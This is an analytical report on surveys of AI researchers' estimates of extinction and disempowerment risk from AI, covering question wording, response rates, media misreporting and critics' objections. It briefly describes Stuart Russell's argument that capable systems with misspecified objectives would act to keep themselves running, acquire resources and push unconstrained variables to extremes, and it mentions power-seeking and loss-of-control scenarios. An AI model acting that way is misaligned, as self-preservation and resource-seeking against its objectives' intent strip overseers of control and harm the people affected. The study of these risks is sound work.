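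The comparison is loose in other ways too. The trait question asks only about 2043, so the answers don't show what respondents expect after that. Even one system that tried to gain power and failed would count. People could also lose control of AI that doesn't seek power, for instance by relying on systems whose behavior they can't predict. The high ratings for unexpected and surprising behavior are more relevant to that risk than the low rating for power-seeking.

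### Stuart Russell's argument

AI Impacts also asked roughly half of the participants to judge an argument by computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell's concern is that machines will become very good at making decisions that serve the wrong objective, not that they will become conscious. He argues that the objective people give a system may not match human values, which are hard to specify, and that any sufficiently capable system will act to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

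Russell then argues that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them (k < n), it will often push the others to extremes. He summarizes the result as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Suppose a system runs a factory and controls output, cost and pollution, but its objective is only output minus cost. If polluting much more would raise output slightly, the system will do it, because its objective doesn't include pollution.

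| Question about the problem | Answers | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it important? | 1,322 | 14% said not real or not important | 32% said moderately important | 54% said very important or among the most important in the field |
| Is work on it valuable today, compared with other AI problems? | 1,321 | 30% said less or much less | 39% said as valuable | 31% said more or much more |
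| Is it hard, compared with other AI problems? | 1,274 | 13% said easier or much easier | 30% said as hard | 57% said harder or much harder |

The 54% shows that researchers take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how many expect a catastrophe. Russell's passage doesn't mention extinction, and a system that pursues the wrong objective can do ordinary damage, as the factory does. Someone who gives human extinction a 0.1% chance could still call the problem very important.

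The wording may also have encouraged agreement. Respondents read a persuasive argument without a counterargument, and three of the five answer options about importance began with "Yes". The question about the value of work on the problem had a more balanced scale, and responses to it were almost evenly split.

Another survey asked researchers in computational linguistics whether they agreed with a statement, without presenting an argument for it. In that 2022 survey, cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% of 327 participants agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The word "plausible" sets no probability threshold, so two people who both give such a catastrophe a 5% chance may answer differently.

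Russell's argument could also help to explain the gap between the control question and the general extinction question. The extinction questions came at the end of the survey, so about half of the respondents should have read the argument before they reached them. If people give higher answers to the control question because it brings to mind a danger they had overlooked, the gap should be smaller among those who had already read the argument. The comparison would be fair, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, but it would be imprecise. The whole gap was 3.2 percentage points, and the margin of error for the difference between the two halves would be nearly five points.

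### Worries in researchers' own words

All of these questions name a danger for the respondent. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) instead asked researchers to name one: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The team, based at University College London, collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. This pool is broader than the ESPAI's and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random, and offered no payment. In June and July 2024, 7,595 of them started the survey, which gives the stated response rate of 7.6%. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses.

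The question about worries drew 3,718 answers. The team sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

Only 3.4% of the answers (about 126) mentioned existential risk, which the team defined as fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

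Loss of control is a wider topic than existential risk, and the team also had categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Because categories can overlap, the share of answers in at least one of the three is between 4.0% and 8.4%. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, but a single category with 8.4% would have ranked fourth, just behind misinformation. The ranking therefore depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. If a researcher wrote only "losing control of AI", the answer might have been put under alignment and control even if the researcher was thinking of extinction.

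### How 3% and 5% can both be right

The open question asks for a person's greatest worry, while the extinction questions ask how likely one outcome is. Suppose every researcher gives extinction a 5% chance and serious harm from misinformation a 90% chance. If they all name the likelier harm as their greatest worry, nobody mentions extinction, even though the median probability for it is 5%.

Other dangers also come up far less often when people have to name one themselves. The categories in the two surveys don't match exactly, and the respondents came from different pools, but the difference is large.

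| Worry | ESPAI, 2023: substantial or extreme concern when listed | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024: named without a list |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% | 8.8% |
| Manipulation | 79% | 1.9% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools | 73% | 10.6% (malicious use of any kind) |
| Inequality | 71% | 3.8% |
| AI with badly set or wrong goals | More than 30% for each of two scenarios | 4.0% (alignment and control), 3.4% (existential risk) |

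The 3.4% figure for extinction doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned about it. By the same reasoning, the 1.9% figure for manipulation would show that they are unconcerned about manipulation, which 79% of the ESPAI respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. The title of Karanam's article asks whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat and continues "Our survey suggests not", a stronger conclusion than the question supports. Karanam more carefully notes in the text that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

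The open answers are still good evidence about priorities. Very few of these researchers consider extinction the main worry, though a median of 5% could easily lead readers to think otherwise.

The rare mentions may also be a sign that many respondents had no settled opinion on extinction until a survey asked for one. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* similarly argues that most machine-learning researchers will give a number on request, but have nothing in mind that works like a probability of an AI catastrophe. That would explain both the rare mentions and the sensitivity to wording. But people can hold a firm opinion about a danger and still worry more about something else, so the rare mentions alone are weak evidence for this view.

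Asking the same people twice would be a better test. A survey could begin with the open question, ask for the probability of extinction at the end, and repeat that last question six months later. If people who never mentioned extinction gave nearly the same number both times, they probably had an opinion all along. If their numbers moved between 1% and 20%, the first answer was probably a guess made on the spot.

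### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues think the 2023 ESPAI was "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings". They object that it treated AI researchers as having special knowledge of the future. In their view, asking these researchers for predictions and probabilities reveals very little about how uncertain they are or how much they disagree, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

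The objection applies more to the headline figure of 5% than to the whole survey. Asking for the probability of extinction does determine in advance which risk the respondent will discuss. But the ESPAI also included a list of eleven scenarios, in which misinformation ranked first, and 115 people used an "other" option to add a worry of their own. Grace and colleagues also published the spread of the probabilities, which shows wide disagreement. Open questions miss information too, since a person who writes "misinformation" leaves no record of what they think about extinction.

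Grace had criticized the other team's method before their paper came out, in an AI Impacts *FAQ* that discusses an earlier release of their results. Grace wrote that their survey was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI but appeared worse in most relevant ways. Its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for the ESPAI, and it didn't seem to report any effort to reduce or measure bias from people declining to take part. Its choice of population also wasn't transparent, and it had apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys.

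The 4% and 7.6% response rates describe the same survey. Dividing the 4,260 analyzed responses by the 99,516 invitations gives 4.3%, while counting everyone who started gives 7.6%. The ESPAI's 15% likewise includes people who didn't finish. Counting only completed surveys is fairer and gives about 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues and 14% for the ESPAI, which is a large difference, as Grace says.

The 2026 paper answers some of the other points. It describes how the team built its list of authors and explains that the analysis covers only completed surveys from people who clicked "yes" on the consent form, which probably accounts for the missing 20%. The ESPAI team compared respondents with non-respondents on gender, region, citations and other traits, but the 2026 paper doesn't make such a comparison. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely, and a footnote refers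 readers to Grace's *FAQ* for a response on the methods of both surveys.

Low participation could have made the 3.4% too high or too low. Researchers who fear extinction may have been more willing to answer a survey about AI's risks, or they may have ignored one from a team that studies the social side of technology. Even with a better sample, the share would probably be far below the half or more of ESPAI respondents who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance. Most of that difference comes from asking for one greatest worry instead of a probability.

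## How the answers were reported and criticised

In 2023, people debating AI in public often cited the ESPAI for the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, presented the claim to technologists and decision-makers at a private gathering in San Francisco. Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma* dates the talk to 9 March 2023.

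The podcast page for the talk, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), followed on 24 March. Its first listed takeaway is that one AI researcher in two puts the risk of humans going extinct "from their inability to control AI" at 10% or more. On the same day, Harris and Raskin published an essay in the New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) attributed the figure to "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies".

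The figure comes from the 2022 control question, which 162 people answered. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the site Warp News that May, Sundin counted 81 who gave a probability of 10% or more. That is exactly half, with a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points. The "over 700" are the 738 people who answered any part of the survey. AI Impacts had picked them because they published at two machine-learning conferences, whether or not they worked for a leading company.

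Raskin also cited the survey on NBC Nightly News that month. According to the transcript in *Video Link*, the presenter Lester Holt told viewers that "nearly half" of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome like human extinction. The three versions match three different questions.

| Version | Cause | Outcome | Closest question | Answers in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
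| Podcast page | Inability to control AI | Extinction | Control question | 162 people, 50% at 10% or more |
| New York Times essay | Future AI systems | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | General extinction question | 149 people, fewer than half at 10% or more |
| NBC | AI | An extremely bad outcome like human extinction | Five-way question | 559 people, 48% at 10% or more |

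The podcast page leaves out disempowerment, though it gives the right cause. The essay mentions disempowerment but changes the cause, so it describes a different question, for which the median answer was 5%. Its claim that "half" answered 10% or more is therefore wrong, though perhaps only slightly, since that median allows at most 74 of the 149 people (49.7%) to have done so.

NBC's version was the most accurate. It left out the assumption that HLMI will exist, but it was based on more than three times as many answers as the control question received. Harris and Raskin could have made nearly the same argument using the five-way question.

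The claim lost more detail as other people repeated it. Sundin quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote in Time, without mentioning control or disempowerment, that half of AI researchers put the chance of AI "causing human extinction" at 10% or more. By 8 May, Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) was describing the survey's respondents as researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to".

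### Two fact-checks and an airplane

In a 2023 post, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also fact-checked the claim that half of the field sees a 10% chance that AI "will kill us all", and was unconvinced by the survey.

Sundin's main objection was that the control question had a response rate of 4%, since 162 of the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted had answered it. This is a misunderstanding, because AI Impacts put the question to only some of its participants. If a team invites 1,000 people, 200 take part, and each question goes to a random 40 of them, every question gets answers from 4% of the people invited even if nobody refuses to answer. The relevant response rate is closer to the survey's 17%, less any loss from people who gave up partway.

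Sundin's stronger objection was that campaigners had picked the question with the higher of two medians. He also showed that the same survey could easily support a cheerful headline. In the five-way question, 110 people gave "extremely good" a probability of at least 50%, while 50 people gave "extremely bad" at least 50%. The means for the two good outcomes add up to 50%, so one could report that AI researchers see a "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise". Sundin meant this as a parody, since half of that 50% is for outcomes that are only good on balance.

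The New York Times essay opened with the question of whether readers would board an airplane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of a crash that would kill everyone on board. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa objected the next day that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and extensive data, while the estimates about AI are "just made-up numbers" (Giansiracusa, 2023). Sundin added that nobody has a blueprint for this airplane, and compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet.

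These objections show that the 10% is much less reliable than an engineer's estimate, but not that it is too high. Passengers would probably also stay off a plane if they heard that nobody could estimate its risk of crashing. The ESPAI results show a different weakness in the comparison. An engineer with good data should give the same risk of a crash however the question is phrased, but AI researchers gave a higher number when the question specified a cause.

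### Mistakes about the 2023 results

AI Impacts released its 2023 results in early January 2024, and several news outlets misreported them within weeks.

Felton's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (4 January 2024) called 5% the "mean prediction" for both the general extinction question and the hundred-year question. In fact, 5% was the median for both, and the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported an "average estimate" of 5%. A median is a kind of average, but most readers will understand "average" as the mean.

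IT Brew also described the 5% as the chance of human extinction, although respondents had given one number covering both extinction and disempowerment.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* combined two questions when it reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The control question asked about uncontrollable AI and had a median of 10%, while the 5% came from the questions that didn't mention control. The mistake is understandable, because a reader would expect the more specific scenario to have the lower number. Gizmodo also wrote that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction "a non-zero possibility", but 48% of them had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so the share above zero must have been at least as large.

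Another misreading of the 5% median is that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts noted that this would be "much less alarming". The claim is also false, whether "expect" means giving that outcome at least a 5% chance, as 58% of respondents did in 2023, or at least an even chance, as 9% did in 2022.

AI Impacts caused one of the errors itself. In the body of their preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or disempowerment, but they labeled the chart of the same numbers "10% or higher". Felton quoted the sentence. DailyAI reproduced a social media post in which AI Impacts said that about a third to a half of respondents "give over 10%". The peer-reviewed version of October 2025 has "at least a 10% chance" in its abstract but still has "greater than 10%" in the text. The difference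 matters because many respondents probably answered exactly 10%.

### Personal estimates in 2026

AI Impacts has since worded its own summary more carefully. In the October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace writes that the median view among the thousands surveyed gives "extinction or similar" a probability of at least 5%. This wording correctly identifies the figure as a median and doesn't limit the outcome to extinction.

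Much of the public debate has shifted from surveys to famous individuals' estimates, often called "p(doom)". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* used the airplane comparison again, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

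These estimates are harder to compare than the ESPAI's answers, because the people who gave them weren't all asked the same question. Axios listed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction alongside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

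A February 2026 survey did use a common question, but with a very different group. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, the organizers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to make their answers public gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median for the ESPAI's hundred-year question.

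The wording can't easily explain such a large difference. The summit question didn't specify AI as the cause, so a nuclear war or a pandemic would count, and it didn't require the disempowerment to be "severe". Both changes broaden the event, but the deadline, more than twenty years earlier than the hundred-year question's, narrows it. A more likely reason is that people who devote their careers to preventing a catastrophe usually think it has a fair chance of happening. If such people were also much more willing than their colleagues to fill in the ESPAI, its results would be too high.

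### The critics in Scientific American

In Scientific American's 2024 article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers raised that worry about the 2023 survey and also objected to the questions.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat. This is plausible, because a researcher who has never considered the matter can infer from the question that someone thinks it worth asking. An answer of 0% seems overconfident, so the researcher gives a small number, and even a small probability of extinction is enough for a headline. Dietterich also said that almost any result from the questions that assume HLMI could support alarming conclusions.

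Dietterich received an invitation, read the questions and declined. If other researchers who reject the premise do the same, the people most likely to answer 0% will be missing from the data, and those who remain have just read a question that discourages them from answering 0%. Both problems would then push the estimates up.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invites speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. That fairly describes the general extinction question, but the control question loosely specifies a mechanism, and respondents gave higher answers to it. More detail might make the answers more meaningful, but there is no reason to expect them to be less alarming.

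Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because it came from strangers. She suspected that people who get less email and are keener to be heard, often junior researchers, would be overrepresented. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to "extremely bad", which somewhat eases the first concern. The data can't show whether leaving out the ethics conferences affected the results, because researchers who publish only there weren't on the mailing list.

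Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding, some of which comes from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and takes existential risk from AI seriously. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that money for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that the team pays much of it to respondents to reduce bias. The exact questions are public, so readers can judge whether they are loaded without knowing who paid for them.

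### What AI Impacts can say about participation

Grace's main defense is that most people couldn't have known the survey would ask about risk when they decided whether to take it. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Some recipients may have recognized Grace's name or the organizations behind the survey, but in 2022 AI Impacts tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of two institutes known for work on existential risk, and found no systematic difference in response rates. Grace acknowledges that this wasn't a careful experiment.

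The second part of the defense is that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. More would have left if talk of extinction had put many of them off, so this is good evidence against bias from dropouts in 2023. It supports the claim that Harris and Raskin made famous less strongly, because that claim comes from the 2022 survey, which only 73% finished. The best support for that claim is that the control question gave almost the same result a year later, when 51% of 661 people gave a probability of 10% or more.

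The completion rate also leaves out people like Dietterich, who looked at the questions and never began. According to the *FAQ*, around 15% of those who looked, or about 490 people, left without answering anything. Grace considers the possible bias small, because these people could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions human extinction.

At least 55% of the answers to the three extinction questions were 5% or higher. Answers from the 490 people who left would have pulled the combined median below 5% only if fewer than about a quarter of those answers were 5% or higher. That would make the people who left far less worried than those who stayed, which is possible for those who left in protest but unlikely for those who were just busy.

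The researchers who never opened the survey are a much larger group, and the results could change visibly if more worried researchers were slightly more willing to take part than less worried ones. Suppose that half of the researchers AI Impacts contacted would answer 5% or more, and that 16.5% of that half take part, compared with 13.5% of the other half. The overall response rate is then 15%, as it was in 2023, and 55% of the respondents come from the more worried half. The vague invitation makes such a difference less likely, but a gap of three percentage points would be hard to notice.

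Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and Grace treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who came from the AI safety community. If all of them had answered the general extinction question like the summit attendees, with a mean of 34%, everyone else would have averaged about 14%, and the overall mean of 16.2% would be only two points too high. The median of 5% seems even less affected, since Grace found the same median among people who had given the subject little thought.

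Some known differences in participation would bias the results the other way. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and they gave higher answers to the extinction questions. Women were about 66% as likely to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the researchers.

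This evidence makes it implausible that the 5% median came from a large group of respondents who were already very worried about AI. A moderate bias toward worried respondents is still possible, and it would also affect the mean and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more. But it couldn't explain why the control question got higher answers than the general one, because AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents from the same pool to the two questions.

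### The objection about wording

AI Impacts' defense deals mostly with who answered, whereas Dietterich's first objection was about what respondents read. Random assignment shows how answers differ between the extinction questions, but not how any of these questions affects someone who would not otherwise have thought about extinction, because all three versions mention it and nearly every respondent had already seen it as an example in the five-way question.

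Grace points out that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. This makes the survey as a whole less one-sided than its critics suggest. An analyst could check whether it changed the answers by comparing the two halves in the public data.

An experiment by Karger and others, which both Grace's *FAQ* and the preprint discuss, suggests that the form of the question can greatly affect the answers. Some college graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in a different form.

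Grace doubts that ESPAI respondents write 5% when they mean something tiny. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and many respondents gave answers well above 5%, which are unlikely all to be failed attempts to express a tiny number. Grace also notes that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily better. These are good arguments against the idea that respondents make mistakes when converting their beliefs into percentages. They are weaker against the possibility that a respondent had no particular belief and chose 5% because it looked suitably small on a scale from 0 to 100, and might have chosen 1 in 10,000 in the other format for the same reason.

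The *FAQ* lists inconsistent answers to different framings as the survey's first limitation. Elsewhere it calls the finding of at least 5% "robust across question variants" and mentions in brackets that one question got 10%. Both statements can be true, since the result can stay above 5% in every version and still vary with the wording. But Grace doesn't explain there why the question about a narrower event was the one that got 10%.

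## What the gaps say about respondents' beliefs

Grace's two claims, that the answers vary with the framing and that the median is robust, rest on the same numbers.

| Question | Wave | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-way question, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| General extinction question | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | Below 50% |
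| Control question | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 50% |
| Five-way question, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General extinction question | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control question | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year question | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

(For 2022, the 50% is Sundin's count, and the limit for the general extinction question follows from its median.)

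Every median is 5% or 10%, and every mean is well above its median. In both waves the five-way question had the lowest mean and the control question the highest. The medians are a poor guide to the size of the gaps. In 2023 the general extinction question had the same median as the five-way question and a different one from the control question, but its mean was 7.2 points from the five-way question's and only 3.2 points from the control question's.

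Respondents could have produced these numbers in several ways. They may share a rough sense that the risk is small but real. They may hold different views about different outcomes and causes, which their answers reflect. Or they may have had no number in mind until they took the survey. Knowing how much wording affects answers elsewhere in the survey helps in judging between these explanations.

### Every task and every occupation

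The survey's largest known wording effect is on forecast dates. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable forecasts for HLMI, which covers every task, and another 774 did so for the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI and should be at least as probable by any given date. Respondents reversed this order, as they did with the general and control questions.

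Some respondents gave the probability that each milestone would arrive within a fixed number of years, which makes the two reversals easier to compare. Tom Adamczewski published these raw answers in an analysis for AI Impacts.

| Period | HLMI, median | HLMI, mean | Full automation, median | Full automation, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 18% | 0% | 6% |
| 20 years | 30% | 35% | 2% | 12% |
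| 40 years | 50% | 55% | Not asked | Not asked |
| 50 years | Not asked | Not asked | 10% | 25% |

For the 20-year period, the mean for HLMI was about 2.8 times the mean for full automation. The mean for the control question was only 1.2 times the mean for the general extinction question. The reversal that attracted so much attention is small by this survey's standards. It may not need an explanation specific to catastrophes, since researchers made a much larger error of the same kind about the progress of their own technology.

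Forecasts of even the same event can differ greatly depending on how the question is asked. Respondents who were asked how likely it was that machines could fully automate the work of a retail salesperson by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. When other respondents were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap between HLMI and full automation. The gap would be a framing effect if respondents took the two to be the same event, but the questions also differed in ways that could have mattered. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before forecasting full automation, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then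 name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Those who forecast HLMI weren't asked to do this first.

The instruction about disruption can't explain much of the gap by itself. The mean for full automation within ten years is a third of the mean for HLMI. If the instruction explained the whole gap, respondents would have to believe there was roughly a two in three chance of something seriously disrupting science within a decade.

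The examples are a more plausible cause. The largest group of write-in answers about the last occupation to be automated (91) fell under "computer and mathematical" jobs, and the next largest under the sciences. Many respondents had therefore just been thinking about work like their own and why it is hard to automate. The phrase "every task" covers the same obstacles but doesn't bring them to mind. If this is right, specific examples made full automation seem further away by reminding respondents of obstacles, whereas naming loss of control made catastrophe seem more likely by reminding them of a danger.

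In their preprint, Grace and colleagues add two explanations from testing the questions. Respondents may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. They may also have forecast when employers would actually replace people, although they were told in the definition to consider only what is feasible. Either explanation would make the forecasts consistent, because the two groups would have been forecasting different events.

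People who cite the survey often choose one of the two forecasts. Adamczewski checked 20 academic works that cite the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both. Adamczewski combines the answers into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The same approach would work less well for the questions about catastrophe. HLMI and full automation are arguably one event under two names, but an average of the general, control and hundred-year answers wouldn't be the probability of any single event.

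### A rough view that the risk is real

The simplest explanation is that the typical AI researcher believes there is a small but real chance of a catastrophe, and reports it as whichever round number comes to mind. The consistency of the medians supports this. AI Impacts asked about such outcomes eight times across the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves, counting each question in each wave separately. Six of the medians were 5% and two were 10%, which are neighbouring answers for people who round to the nearest five. Grace and colleagues consider the similarity across questions, waves and groups of respondents robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk.

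The 2023 medians for different groups of respondents are also fairly close. The column for the extinction questions appears to combine all three wordings.

| Group | Extinction questions | "Extremely bad" | "On balance bad" | "Extremely good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had thought little or very little about the subject | 5% | 5% | 12% | 10% |
| Had thought a lot or a great deal | 9% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
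| First degree in Asia | 10% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| First degree in North America | 5% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Works in academia | 5% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Works in industry | 5% | 5% | 15% | 12.75% |

The median answer to the extinction questions was also 5% among people who took their first degree in Europe. Because people round their answers, the higher medians for two of the groups may exaggerate how much those groups' opinions differ from everyone else's.

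The same paper reports a much larger gap, which can't be right as printed: 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave "extremely bad" a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. The first group's median answer was 5%, but if 71% had answered above 10%, the median would be above 10% too. The percentages also don't fit the overall result. They would mean that about 1,000 people in the two groups answered above 10%. Only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents answered 10% or more, so almost none of the roughly 970 people outside the two groups could have done so.

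If respondents only have a rough view, their answers should be imprecise but not lean in a particular direction. Some would write 5% where they might have written 10%, and others would do the opposite. In groups of this size such errors nearly cancel out, so the means should be almost equal wherever people see the questions as roughly the same. They aren't, and chance is unlikely to explain the 7.2-point and 3.2-point gaps. A rough view can explain why the medians stay between 5 and 10%, but something else must explain why some wordings consistently draw higher answers.

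The account also describes only the middle of the group. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability below 5%, so a large minority may see no real risk.

### Could 5% mean one in a million?

A more radical objection is that respondents who answer 5% may just mean "very unlikely". If so, the typical respondent might consider the risk negligible. This objection is based on the 2023 experiment by Karger and others, in which estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events.

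Grace's main reply is that someone who means a tiny number would write 0 or 1% rather than 5%. Some answers could still be misleading. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This wouldn't affect the median and would barely affect the mean.

Grace also argues that people who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines have probably come across other unlikely events to compare them with. If such comparisons drastically lowered people's estimates, this group should give much lower numbers than everyone else, but its median was higher, at 9% rather than 5%.

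These people may have started thinking about the subject because they were already worried, which weakens this argument. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss how hard the comparison is to interpret. Comparing each person's estimate before and after seeing the examples would avoid the problem.

Another result from Karger and others suggests that practice with small probabilities might affect people's answers. They asked 88 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38%, about an eighth of the 3% median among AI experts. The superforecasters may have disagreed with the experts about AI, so this doesn't show that the experts meant less than they wrote. It is very unlikely that the ESPAI's 5% stood for one in a million, but more plausible that some of the people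 who wrote 5% would settle on 1 or 2% after careful thought.

### Different views of different events

The questions describe different events, so respondents may have good reasons for giving different answers. Someone may fear permanent disempowerment but not consider it "extremely bad", or expect a catastrophe from AI less capable than HLMI. If so, the variation in the table reflects what researchers believe, and combining the questions would lose that information.

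This account is hard to refute with the five-way question, because it is compatible with almost any relationship between that question and the others. But it clearly predicts that neither of the narrower extinction questions should get higher answers than the general one. The answers to the hundred-year question fit this prediction, but the answers to the control question were higher than those to the general one.

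This explanation could still hold if enough respondents took loss of control as given, but then the 10% median would not measure what researchers believe.

The medians by region also don't fit the suggestion that people who gave a high answer to the extinction question and a low one for "extremely bad" put permanent disempowerment under "on balance bad". People who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median to the extinction questions than those who studied in North America, and the same median for "extremely bad". If the suggestion were right, their median for "on balance bad" should have been higher too, but it was lower, at 10% compared with 15%. Medians don't show how individuals combined their answers, so this doesn't rule the suggestion out.

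Still, the survey contains good evidence that respondents can reason coherently about probabilities. Each forecast for a milestone consisted of three pairs of years and probabilities, which the respondent could see together. The probability that something has happened can't fall as time passes, so Grace and colleagues discarded the 555 answers in which it did, about 3% of the 17,793 they checked. Respondents therefore rarely broke this rule when they could see all the numbers it applied to. The large contradictions are between groups who saw different questions, so no individual had a chance to notice them.

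It is unclear whether respondents who gave coherent answers held consistent views before the survey. Some may have, and others may have made up a first number and then chosen two more to agree with it.

### No settled number

The remaining explanation is that most respondents had no probability of catastrophe in mind when they opened the survey. They formed one from whatever the question made them think of, so the wording contributed to the answer. Few had a particular interest in the subject, and the survey was short. Adamczewski makes a similar point about the timing forecasts, which depend so heavily on the framing that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree.

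This account best explains the puzzling results in the table, since the conjunction effect and partition dependence could easily shift numbers that people make up on the spot. The timing questions show that wording can shift answers by much more than the gaps in the table.

If the wording helps produce the answers, the same wording should produce similar answers from similar people each time, so stable results between waves are only weak evidence against an effect of wording. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the median probabilities of explosive technological progress within two years and within thirty years of HLMI also each stayed the same across the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers may have held those views throughout, or three groups may have made up similar answers on the spot.

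A bigger weakness is that the account predicts very little in advance. Answers were lower when the question included "within the next 100 years", but the phrase could have made the danger feel closer and raised them. The account would have fitted that result just as well, because it allows any wording to push answers in any direction. It is testable only with a further claim about what each phrase brings to mind.

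People who had thought a lot about the subject should be more likely to have a settled number, so it seems their answers should depend less on the question. But their medians were 5% for "extremely bad" and 9% for the extinction questions, while the median among people who had thought little about it was 5% for both. If anything, this favours the idea that people who know the subject distinguish between outcomes. This evidence is weak, because a median can stay at 5% while the mean changes a lot, and the answers to the control question may have raised the 9%.

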